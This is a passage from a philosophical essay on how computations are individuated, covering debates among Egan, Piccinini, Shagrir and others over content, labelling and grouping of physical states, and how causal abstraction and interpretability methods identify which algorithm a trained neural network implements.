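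In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that they have confused content with what helps determine it. The relation between a cell and the cue that makes it fire is usually causal, and it is part of the theory. Scientists may start from a guess about content, and that guess can help them find a vehicle without being part of what makes it that vehicle. She adds that scientists want theories that also hold in surroundings where the original gloss would not apply.

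Egan had given William Bechtel a similar answer about place cells, which are cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location. Bechtel thought that neuroscientists were trying to find out what these cells represent. Egan thought their achievement was to discover which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing affects the rat's later behaviour. In her view, saying that the cells represent places adds nothing to what researchers then know.

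Egan is right that the way scientists find something need not be part of their theory of it. But her reply doesn't fully answer Mace and Roskies. Researchers group many different patterns of firing into one vehicle partly because those patterns occur with the same stimulus, and their interests affect which stimulus they study. Egan says in a comment on her precis that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic notion. So practical choices affect which vehicles the theory includes. They don't affect whether those vehicles have the causes and effects that the theory assigns them, and that independence may be all the realism Egan needs.

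*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* offers a more direct challenge, based on a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao (2017). It argues that the study individuates neural states by their contents, and that what the system can discriminate and decode determines those contents, regardless of what researchers find convenient. Applied to the frog, this might mean that if no later stage of its brain can tell a fly from a pellet, the state represents small dark moving things, even for a biologist who cares only about flies. A teleological theorist would object that the frog needs food, not pellets, so the dispute would continue, but it would be about frogs rather than biologists' purposes.

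Rescorla thinks Egan's account is false of Bayesian psychology, which treats perception as inference under uncertainty. Its models classify perceptual states by what they estimate, such as the shape of a distant object. Egan replies that these models do not yet specify any internal structures that could serve as vehicles, so they posit no representations in her sense. We can't tell whether the contents belong to the theory or to a gloss until someone works out how the brain carries out the inferences, so for this part of psychology her account is a prediction about unfinished theories.

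## Can rival computations be told apart without content?

Piccinini and Egan both need an answer to Shagrir's argument about devices that carry out two computations at once, because neither wants distal content to determine which one counts. Some philosophers who share that aim deny that we have to choose between the rival computations. Others look for a way to choose without appealing to content.

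Gate G raises the labelling problem, and Shagrir's three-range device P adds the grouping problem. An answer may have to solve both. Piccinini takes only the grouping problem seriously. In a 2020 passage that Fresco and colleagues quote, he calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" and says it doesn't alter how the system works.

### One pattern under both descriptions

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that we can identify the computation a gate performs from a table of its voltages alone. He compares two gates. The first outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The second outputs 0 volts if both inputs are 0 volts, and 5 volts otherwise. We can't tell from the voltages which is the AND gate and which is the OR gate. But if we give each gate one input of 0 volts and one of 5, the first outputs 0 volts and the second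 outputs 5. Dewhurst holds that this difference is enough to distinguish their computations, and that calling either one an AND gate adds an interpretation the computation doesn't require.

He treats P in the same way. P has three kinds of digit, and a table of what it does with all three fully describes its computation. The AND and OR descriptions each leave out a difference that P responds to.

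This solves both problems, but it separates machines that most people would group together. Shagrir's adding machine uses the three-range gates P and Q, while an ordinary one uses gates with two ranges. Both add binary digits in the same way, yet Dewhurst has to say that they perform different computations, because one has three kinds of digit and the other has two. He accepts this, saying that the two machines run the same algorithm but that we would miss something interesting if we ignored the difference in their computational structure.

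Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems perform the same computation, because no two chips are physically identical. He is unsure how a mechanist should respond. One option is to let experts decide which differences matter, as specialists do when they compare two people's hearts and arteries. He also suggests that the relevant properties are those the machine's own components can detect.

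Coelho Mollo's version of the mechanistic account develops that last idea. On his view, two voltages are the same digit if the whole device treats them alike, and two devices perform the same computation if they transform their digits in the same pattern. A gate that works by water pressure can therefore perform the same computation as an electrical one. Shagrir also lists Colin Klein among those who leave the assignment of logical values out of computational theories. The title of Klein's forthcoming paper, *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*, suggests his reason. If AND and OR are the same pattern with the labels swapped, a gate that fits both descriptions performs a single computation, which can be called either AND or OR.

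The digits are hard to tell apart once we drop the voltages and keep only the pattern. Suppose Dewhurst's two gates are in one device and receive the same inputs. Swapping the two voltages throughout turns each gate's table into the other's, so the device as a whole has the same pattern as before, and nothing in that pattern distinguishes one digit from the other. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) discusses this objection, which Doherty had raised, and the parallel case of the two square roots of −1. Mathematicians can swap *i* and −*i* without changing the structure of the complex numbers, yet they still count two roots. The parallel makes the objection look less serious, since a pattern can likewise have two digits without any fact about which of them is 1.

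*In defense of the semantic view of computation* replies that falling back on a more basic structure might undermine computational equivalence, the classification of different machines as performing the same computation. The objection applies to Coelho Mollo as well as Dewhurst, since an adder with three digits doesn't have the same pattern as an adder with two. Their best answer is that machines can match in one respect and differ in another. Shagrir's machine matches the ordinary adder when its voltages are grouped one way and a pair of OR gates when they are grouped the other way. Both comparisons are correct and can be made without mentioning content.

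But neither comparison shows which pattern explains what the machine is doing on a particular occasion. Dewhurst grants that context determines which logical operation is of explanatory interest, and denies only that this is part of individuating the computation. Someone who expects the computation itself to explain how a machine adds will still want to know which features of the context determine the operation.

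### The nearest inputs and outputs

Piccinini thinks that what a system computes can depend on how it interacts with its immediate surroundings. In an animal, he says, the relevant functions reach only as far as "sensory receptors and muscle fibers".

This works well in some cases. Suppose P's output drives a motor that starts at 6.5 volts. The motor stays off at both low and middle voltages, which gives us a reason to group them. If the motor instead starts at 3.5 volts, it runs at both middle and high voltages, which gives us a reason to group those. An engineer can measure either threshold without asking what the voltages mean.

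It works less well if the surroundings respond to all three ranges. Fresco and colleagues describe a circuit with the same pattern as P that controls a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90, and a high output by more than 90. If only the largest swing counts as a movement, the circuit computes AND. If the middle swing counts too, it computes inclusive OR. The voltages and swings are the same either way, so nobody can tell which function the circuit computes by observing them.

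Piccinini answers that computing systems usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs. A circuit with three outputs would be needlessly expensive if its makers wanted only two. By this standard, the circuit computes a three-valued function rather than AND or OR.

Fresco and colleagues doubt that systems always perform their maximal task. The arithmetic logic unit of a processor, for example, has more inputs than any one of its operations needs, because some of them select the operation. This example is not decisive, since Piccinini could say that selecting an operation is part of the unit's maximal task. They also argue that evolution doesn't guarantee efficient designs. This point is better, because an animal may have inherited a distinction that it no longer uses.

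*In defense of the semantic view of computation* adds that the arm could have more than three possible movements. Suppose it can stop at a hundred different heights. To find its maximal task, we have to know which differences in height are functionally distinct, and we can't learn that from the arm's movements alone. The grouping problem that arose for the circuit therefore also arises for the circuit and arm together.

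### What the movement is for

In their paper on teleofunction, Fresco and colleagues therefore look at what the behaviour achieves in the wider environment. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors. It swims upward if both sensors receive bright light, drifts if neither receives any light, and swims sideways in all other cases. The plankton's behaviour follows the same pattern as P, with light in place of the input voltages and movement in place of the output.

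Suppose that swimming upward brings the plankton to food near the surface. Dim light then belongs with no light, and sideways swimming with drifting, so the visual system computes AND. Suppose instead that the plankton needs to get away from competitors of its own kind. Swimming in either direction will do, so dim light belongs with bright light, and the system computes inclusive OR. The sensors and fins can be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in distal function, which is what the movement is for in the plankton's surroundings.

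Fresco and colleagues would consider the environment only when facts closer to the system don't settle which computation it performs. If another part of the plankton receives the visual system's output and responds only to the strongest signals, that is enough to favour AND. But if two readings of the computation also fit that part, they would then look to the environment.

Fresco and colleagues accept some odd consequences of their view. Suppose half of the plankton move to new waters, where the part that received the visual system's signals is still useful but no longer depends on those signals. The visual systems of these plankton have then stopped computing, though nothing inside them has changed. Or suppose, as in an objection credited to Shagrir, that a copy of a receiving part that evolved in other plankton appears in one plankton by chance. That plankton is physically identical to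 one in which the part evolved, but the two have different computational capacities because only one part has a history of selection. Fresco and colleagues add that the copy could give the visual system a further function over time if its use of the system's output kept helping the plankton.

The food example is weaker than the one about competition. Fresco and colleagues say that sideways swimming is part of random exploration, while drifting is idle. If exploring helps the plankton find food, then the difference between drifting and swimming sideways matters too, and the function seems to have three values after all. Fresco and colleagues also leave the labelling problem aside, acknowledging in a note that once we group the states, the system still computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. Their proposal helps more with a device such as Q, whose two groupings give different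 functions however we label them.

A semanticist may suspect that distal function is really content, since teleological theories of content also appeal to what a state evolved to do. Fresco and colleagues reply that hearts, wings and legs have functions without representing anything, and that most of these theories require more than a function for a state to have content. Kim Sterelny's theory, for instance, requires that an organism be able to track the same distant thing by several different cues.

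Cases of error show that distal function is not simply content. If the plankton swims upward in darkness, its visual system has miscomputed. If it swims up to a boat's lamp and finds no food, its visual system has computed AND correctly, but the movement has failed to achieve its purpose. We can explain this failure without saying that any state falsely meant "food". Distal function still plays the same role in the argument as content, and it makes the computation depend just as much on distant things. Appealing to it also weakens one reason for avoiding content. A mechanist who relies on such functions is already close to a naturalistic theory of content, so the charge that the semantic view is circular loses some of its force.

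If the plankton tracks food only by light, it represents nothing by Sterelny's standard. Shagrir would then have to say that its visual system doesn't compute, while Fresco and colleagues can say that it computes AND and explain how this helps the plankton eat. The second description seems more useful to a biologist, although the plankton is imaginary and real plankton may not present the same choice.

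### The choice of a labelling scheme

Perhaps the person explaining the system chooses between the rival computations. The philosopher Curtis-Trudel argues in *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022) that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme. If it seems to perform several computations at once, it performs them relative to different schemes. Engineers already say that the same gate computes AND in positive logic, where high is 1, and OR in negative logic, where low is 1.

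This solves Dewhurst's problem with the two adding machines, since they perform the same computation relative to a scheme that groups low and middle voltages together. It also doesn't make computation a matter of opinion, because although we choose the scheme, measurements determine what the device computes under it. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer.

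Paul Schweizer goes further in a 2019 chapter, where he treats computational descriptions as interpretations that people adopt for practical purposes and denies that they mark a deep distinction in nature. This poses little problem for laptops, since Shagrir also allows that a laptop's users help decide what it computes. Brains are more difficult, because no engineer has chosen a scheme for them. If two schemes fit a group of neurons equally well, Curtis-Trudel's view implies that the neurons perform both computations, each relative to its own scheme, and that there is no answer to which one the brain really performs.

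Egan would find this hard to accept in full. According to Shagrir, she wants computational structures to be "as real as written texts, maps and so on". She can let scientists choose which numbers or truth values to assign to a system's states, because she already allows practical reasons to play a role in that choice. But if scientists also chose how to group physical states into vehicles, the vehicles would depend on the scientists' interests, and she would lose the realism that sets vehicles apart from content.

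### An arm that moves at a touch

In a 2026 symposium on Egan's book, Shagrir challenged her with a gate, S, that responds to low voltages (below 5) and high ones (5 to 10). Its output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. He connects it to two touch sensors and an arm in two different ways.

In the either-touch arm, a touch sends a high voltage to the gate, and a high output moves the arm. In the both-touch arm, a touch sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The table shows what happens.

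| Sensors touched | Either-touch arm: inputs → output | Result | Both-touch arm: inputs → output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| Left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| Right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| Both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

Shagrir says that we would explain the either-touch arm by the OR function and the both-touch arm by the AND function, though the gate is the same. Egan dismissed interpretations such as adding presidents because they explain nothing, but she can't dismiss OR or AND that way, since each explains one of the arms. Shagrir thinks content determines which function explains each arm. In the either-touch arm, a high input means pressure on one side, and a high output means pressure on the left or the right.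 In the both-touch arm, a low input means pressure, and a low output means pressure on both sides.

Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts determine what S computes. How S reacts to its inputs depends on its internal causal organisation. The relevant external facts are which voltages reach S and what follows, none of which concerns what represents what. These causal facts may support a gloss in terms of pressure, but the gloss doesn't explain the arm's behaviour or determine what S computes. She concludes that once we have specified how S behaves under different input voltages, its computational description is fully determinate.

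Egan's account of the gate does not fit Shagrir's case. Egan says that S receives high voltages in one setting and low voltages in the other, and that we can interpret it as an OR gate in the first and an AND gate in the second. But the table shows that S receives both high and low voltages in both settings, and always gives the same output for the same inputs. A full specification of its behaviour therefore has the same four rows in each setting, and those rows fit OR and AND equally well.

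Egan's claim about external facts is stronger. The two arms differ in their wiring, meaning which voltage a touch produces and which voltage moves the arm. These are causal differences, and together with S's four rows they explain every movement in the table without assuming that a voltage means pressure. If Egan includes the wiring in her theory, she can explain both arms without distal content. But she must then either accept, as Piccinini does, that what a component computes depends on its connections, or say that S performs only one computation, which we may call OR or AND. If she says S performs only one, the choice of truth values becomes part of the gloss, which Shagrir thinks would undermine her claim that mathematical content belongs to the theory.

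Shagrir's own explanation also has the gap that arose with the car's door sensors. We get OR from the either-touch arm if we label pressure and movement as 1, and AND if we label their absence as 1. The contents he assigns to the voltages don't determine which labeling to use. He needs a further reason to assign 1 to the presence of pressure, and the most likely reason is that we asked why the arm moves rather than why it stays still. That is a fact about our question, so the example supports Curtis-Trudel at least as well as it supports the semantic view.

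The arm example also concerns only labels. Egan concludes that no indeterminacy in computational vehicles requires an appeal to content, but her reply doesn't discuss devices such as P and Q, where the problem is how to group the voltages. She could say that whatever receives the voltages determines the grouping, but that is Piccinini's answer, which has difficulty with arms that respond to every difference in voltage.

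### Pluralism and the evidence that could decide

According to *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, Jonny Lee proposes a pluralist view on which content affects the individuation of some computations but not others. To determine which computation a system performs, one might rely on wiring for a gate with a motor, on distal function for a plankton, and on content for a calculator whose users need numbers.

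Lee also sets out a short argument for the semantic view: computations help explain how systems perform tasks, and we identify tasks by their content, so we must identify computations by content too. Piccinini rejects the assumption that we must classify what does the explaining in the same way as what it explains. Fodor's example of tall parents and their genes shows why Piccinini's rejection is reasonable. So even if adding is a task about numbers, the computation that performs it may be a process on strings.

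Shagrir is sympathetic to pluralism, partly because the meaning of "computation" has changed so much over the past century. But he insists that we can still prefer one conception to another that is incoherent or covers too little. A pluralist also has to explain why content is relevant in some cases and irrelevant in others, since otherwise pluralism is only the observation that each answer has examples in its favour.

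Experiments can help with the grouping problem. An experimenter can keep a device's inputs fixed, raise its output from middle to high, and look for changes further along in the system. If nothing there ever changes, the system doesn't use the difference, and we have a reason to group the two voltages together. If something changes, the experimenter can ask whether the change matters to what the system is for. Biologists could look for a population that has lost one of the two benefits and see whether selection still maintains the behaviour. Neither test requires a theory of content. If tests like these settled nearly every real case, Shagrir's devices would remain possible, but neuroscientists would seldom need content to choose between computations.

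To decide between distal function and content, we would need two systems with the same wiring and functions whose states group differently by content. Such pairs are hard to find. Suppose two factories use identical three-range gauges, but a middle reading is listed as "full" in one factory's manual and "empty" in the other's. If the workers act on the manuals, the gauges also have different functions. If they ignore the manuals, it is doubtful that the readings still have the listed meanings. To show that content does something that function cannot, an example would have to separate meaning from use more cleanly.

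No measurement can settle the labelling problem, because labelling the system's computation AND or OR leads to the same predictions about its voltages and movements. A defender of the semantic view would have to find something that one set of labels explains but that goes unexplained when all the labels are consistently swapped.

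## Which algorithm does a trained network run?

Experimenters can hold an artificial neural network's inputs fixed, change one internal state and record everything that follows, which they can seldom do with a brain. This takes only a few lines of code, because the whole network is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. If causal facts are enough to determine which computation a system performs, they should be enough in this case.

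A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before it by a set of weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The value it passes on is called its activation. We can read every weight of a trained network and test it on any input, and still not know which algorithm it follows.

### Matching the effects of changes

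Causal abstraction is a common way to test a proposed algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn it into an account of implementation. Like Chalmers, they require a system to have the right causal structure, and they use causal abstraction to specify when it does.

They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. We intervene by replacing a rule, most simply by holding a variable at a fixed value. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network. Run(L_i) is then the full set of values we get by running the changed network. We also need two translations. One of them, τ, turns the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns changes to the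 network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. In other words, we can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both routes must lead to the same values.

In the simplest kind of abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups. This is close to Chalmers's requirement that each component of a computation have a separate region, although here some units may belong to no group.

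### Two pairs, same or different

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair matches the relation within the second. Two squares match two smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same, and a square and a circle match a smile and a frown because the objects within each pair are different. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

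An obvious algorithm has three steps. It sets B1 to 1 if the two members of the first pair are the same and to 0 otherwise. It sets B2 in the same way for the second pair. Then it sets the answer, C, to 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. Each step is a logical equivalence, which engineers call an XNOR gate.

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, which are 0 or 1. The function max(0, n) leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. The first layer of hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) computes

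- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

so h1 and h2 are both 0 if the first pair is the same, and one of them is 1 if it is different. The same goes for h3 and h4 and the second pair. The second layer computes

- k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = h1 + h2 and k4 = h3 + h4

and the output is y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4). The preprint gives the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign, but y would then be 1.98 when both pairs are different, and the network would get that case wrong. With −0.99 it works, as the table shows.

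| x1, x2, x3, x4 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

To translate, we let B1 be 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, let B2 be 1 when h3 and h4 are equal, and let C be 1 when y is 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

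So far this shows only that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. To test whether the network runs the algorithm, we give it the third row's input and replace h1 and h2 with their values from the second row, 1 and 0. The hidden units are now 1, 0, 0, 1, and y falls from 0.01 to 0. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 0, so C rises from 0 to 1, which is the translation of y = 0. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, because it gives part of the network the values it would have had on a different input. After every such swap, the network's output still translates to the algorithm's.

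But we could also have let B1 and B2 be 1 when the hidden units are *unequal*. The first two steps would then be exclusive OR gates, which check whether the members of each pair differ, and the last step would still check whether B1 and B2 are equal. This algorithm passes every test that the first one passes, with the same groups of units. This is the labelling problem of gate G again, in a system with no undiscovered states. Dewhurst would presumably say that the two algorithms are one pattern under two descriptions. Someone who thinks that "same, same, compare" and "different, different, compare" are two algorithms has to accept that causal abstraction does not determine which one the network runs.

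### A trained network and a rotation

The example is unusually tidy because its designers chose the weights. In 2024, Atticus Geiger and colleagues looked for the same three-step algorithm in a network that had learned the task through training. They couldn't find it by assigning groups of units to B1 and B2, but they found it after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

Suppose a network uses two quantities, s and t, but one unit holds s − t and another holds s + t, up to a constant scale factor. Neither unit on its own corresponds to s. If we plot the two activations as a point and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis gives s and the other gives t. To change s without changing t, we have to change both units together. Trained networks often spread information over shared units this way, so it would be strange to say that a network lacks s merely because no single unit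 holds it.

The method for finding the rotation is called distributed alignment search. A researcher decides how many of the rotated axes to assign to each variable. A program then takes two inputs, swaps the network's values along one variable's axes between them, and compares the network's output with the output the algorithm gives after the same swap. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs, adjusting the rotation to make the two outputs agree. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps on new pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree.

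Once we permit a rotation, we need to say what else we permit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task with two internal variables. D1 is 1 if the first pair is the same, and D2 is 1 if the two relations match. The circuit computes D2 from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output, so it never checks the second pair separately or uses D1. But if we define B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal, B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same. Under this description, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, although simple changes to the algorithm correspond to odd changes to the circuit. To set B1 to 0, for example, we have to fix D1 and also give D2 a new rule that depends only on the second pair.

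Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, much as Curtis-Trudel defines a gate's computation relative to a labelling scheme. If the class includes translations like this one, they accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. They add that a true claim about implementation may explain very little.

### Any algorithm, if any mapping will do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the class includes every reversible mapping. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm for the task it performs, provided that five assumptions hold:

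1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activations makes the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
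5. The network already gives the correct answers.

The proof constructs the mapping layer by layer. The activation patterns that occur can be put in a numbered list, but the real numbers can't, so there are more than enough real numbers for the patterns. The mapping therefore gives each pattern its own number on every one of the layer's new axes. The value on a single axis then identifies the whole pattern, so it determines the value of whichever variable we assign to that axis. Swapping one axis's value between two runs usually produces a combination that no ordinary input does. The mapping can send such combinations wherever we like, so we send each one to a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such patterns exist.

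The mapping acts as an enormous lookup table, and the result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock. It also undermines Chalmers's reassurance that a system whose components each store the whole previous state would have to grow at every step. Sutter's network doesn't have to grow, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can store any amount of information. Actual computers keep only a few digits of each activation, so the theorem describes an idealised network.

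The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network, with 16 units in each hidden layer, on the same-or-different task. With a linear mapping (essentially a rotation), the score for the three-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With a more flexible mapping, itself a small neural network, the score was almost perfect in every layer, so the drop does not by itself establish where the network keeps its two comparisons. With the most complex mapping they tried, the score was over 80 percent even on a network whose weights were still random.

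They then turned to language models from the Pythia suite, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in their original order or in reverse and so determines which name it supplies. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but flexible mappings reached 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly at every step, including the first.

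A model with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, so the mapping must have supplied most of the method. A perfect score is therefore not enough to show that a network runs an algorithm.

One alternative algorithm for the same-or-different task was harder to fit. It copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, under every mapping tested. The theorem implies that a suitable mapping exists for this algorithm too, if the network meets the theorem's assumptions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too small to learn that mapping.

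### Rivals without elaborate mappings

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether requiring mappings to be simple would leave only one algorithm. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units each that computed exclusive OR. Exclusive OR can be built from simpler gates in many ways. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

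They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute exclusive OR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that would behave like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. This search found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

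Méloux and colleagues counted interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1 as the same, so these numbers do not come from swapping labels. The searches also used the units without transforming them, even by a rotation, so the numbers do not come from elaborate mappings either.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of competing interpretations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

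The circuit counts are weaker evidence than the 159 mappings, which come from interventions on the intact network. The whole network may not rely on a part that can compute exclusive OR alone, and a network with spare units might contain many such parts. The mappings show that a network can be like Shagrir's adding machine without anyone having designed it that way.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that rival algorithms can describe the same network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's without having to decide which is the real one. If every rival algorithm lets us predict and control the network, we might similarly use whichever is convenient.

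Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They argue that each network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its internal structures produce its behaviour. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it gives the same activations as the network at each layer, and not just the same outputs. This would rule out many algorithms that give the right answers. But an algorithm with the variables B1 and B2 doesn't give any activations until someone supplies a mapping, and the dispute is about which mappings to allow. Without a mapping, the only explanation that matches the activations is the network itself, which may well be unique but isn't the simpler explanation we wanted.

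### Only linear maps

The most common restriction is to linear maps, such as rotations, and the reason is mechanical. Each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so if a quantity lies along a direction in the space of activations, the next layer can pick it out in one step. If the quantity can be recovered only by a complicated calculation, later layers would have to perform that calculation before they could use it. This reason doesn't appeal to content, and it resembles Piccinini's suggestion that we decide which voltages to group by looking at whatever receives a gate's output.

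Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the experiments with Juana and Kristi. With the largest Pythia model, a linear map's score rose as the model itself improved, and came close to perfect only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the preference. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

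Some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that used the direction of a set of activations to record which symbol had occurred and its size to record the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both records lie along the same line, and no rotation separates them. Someone who allowed only linear maps would have to say the network doesn't store its symbols, even though it can repeat them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of this sort is definitely non-linear, so the restriction to linear maps may suit those models better than other networks. If so, this is a discovery about language models, and it can't be part of the definition of implementation.

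Allowing only linear maps would also fail to rule out the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Those explanations use mappings simpler than rotations, so any rule that permits rotations will permit them too.

### Content from another source

A defender of the semantic view proposes instead that if we knew what a network's internal states were about, we could reject any mapping that assigned them the wrong content. Geiger and colleagues mention this option and cite Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla for it.

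Their own account of content doesn't help, because it takes the algorithm for granted. On their account, if the inputs to B2 stand for two faces, B2's place in the algorithm makes it represent that the faces have the same expression. The units that correspond to B2 inherit that content. But if the network implements many algorithms, its units inherit many contents, and using those contents to choose an algorithm would be circular. Piccinini's charge of circularity seems fair against a semantic view that got its contents this way.

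The content would have to come from something else, such as what a state carries information about. But in the networks that Sutter's theorem covers, no layer loses any information about the input, so every layer carries information about whether the first pair is the same, whether the second is, whether the relations match, and everything else that depends on the input. To narrow this down, we would have to ask which information the later layers use, which is again a question about causal role.

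Shagrir could argue that a state gets its content from its causal history, which for a trained network is its training. The content would then be independent of the algorithm, but training usually rewards only the final output. Thousands of examples of matching and non-matching pairs may give the output a content such as "the relations match" without determining how the network reaches it. The network could check each pair separately or, like the circuit with D1 and D2, process all four objects together. A semantic theory needs something more specific about the intermediate states, and Geiger and colleagues don't think a purely causal account can provide it.

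Even that wouldn't settle the labels, just as knowing what the car's door sensors meant didn't make gate G an AND gate.

### Predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask which algorithm helps us predict what the network will do next. Suppose a child has mastered the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she follows the three-step algorithm, she should be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, because she only needs to feed the arrows into B2. If she works out the answer from all four objects at once, as the circuit with D1 and D2 does, we have less reason to expect this. The two hypotheses fit her past behaviour equally well but make different predictions about what she will find easy to learn.

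Some mappings clearly fail this test. Sutter and colleagues tried their flexible mapping on sentences whose names were absent from its training data, and it scored low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. The mapping fitted the algorithm to the model on familiar sentences but did not predict what would happen with unfamiliar ones.

The best evidence that a good mapping can help comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used linear maps to locate the variables of algorithms that other researchers had proposed in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then altered the questions they gave the model in ways that should make no difference to the algorithm, such as replacing dollars with lira in a question about whether a price falls within a range. The model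 made more mistakes on the altered questions, and the team tried to predict which ones it would get wrong.

For the task with two names, their most successful method uses the variable that specifies which name to supply. They take the value this variable has when the model reads a new sentence and insert it into several runs on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the model then supplies the name that the algorithm would supply in each of those sentences, the variable seems to be working as usual, and they predict that the model will also complete the new sentence correctly.

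They measured how often a method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the names came from another language, their method scored 0.997, while the best method based on the model's confidence in its own answer scored 0.767. When the currency changed, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631. Their method came first on eight of the ten altered tasks. On one of the other two, a lengthened instruction-following task, the model's confidence scored higher, at 0.931 against 0.860.

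Located variables that scored higher on interchange interventions generally predicted mistakes better, but Huang and colleagues found that this stopped being true as scores approached 100 percent. Some variables in early layers had nearly perfect scores and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Predicting mistakes is therefore a separate test from fitting the effects of interventions, and researchers can use it to choose between variables that both fit.

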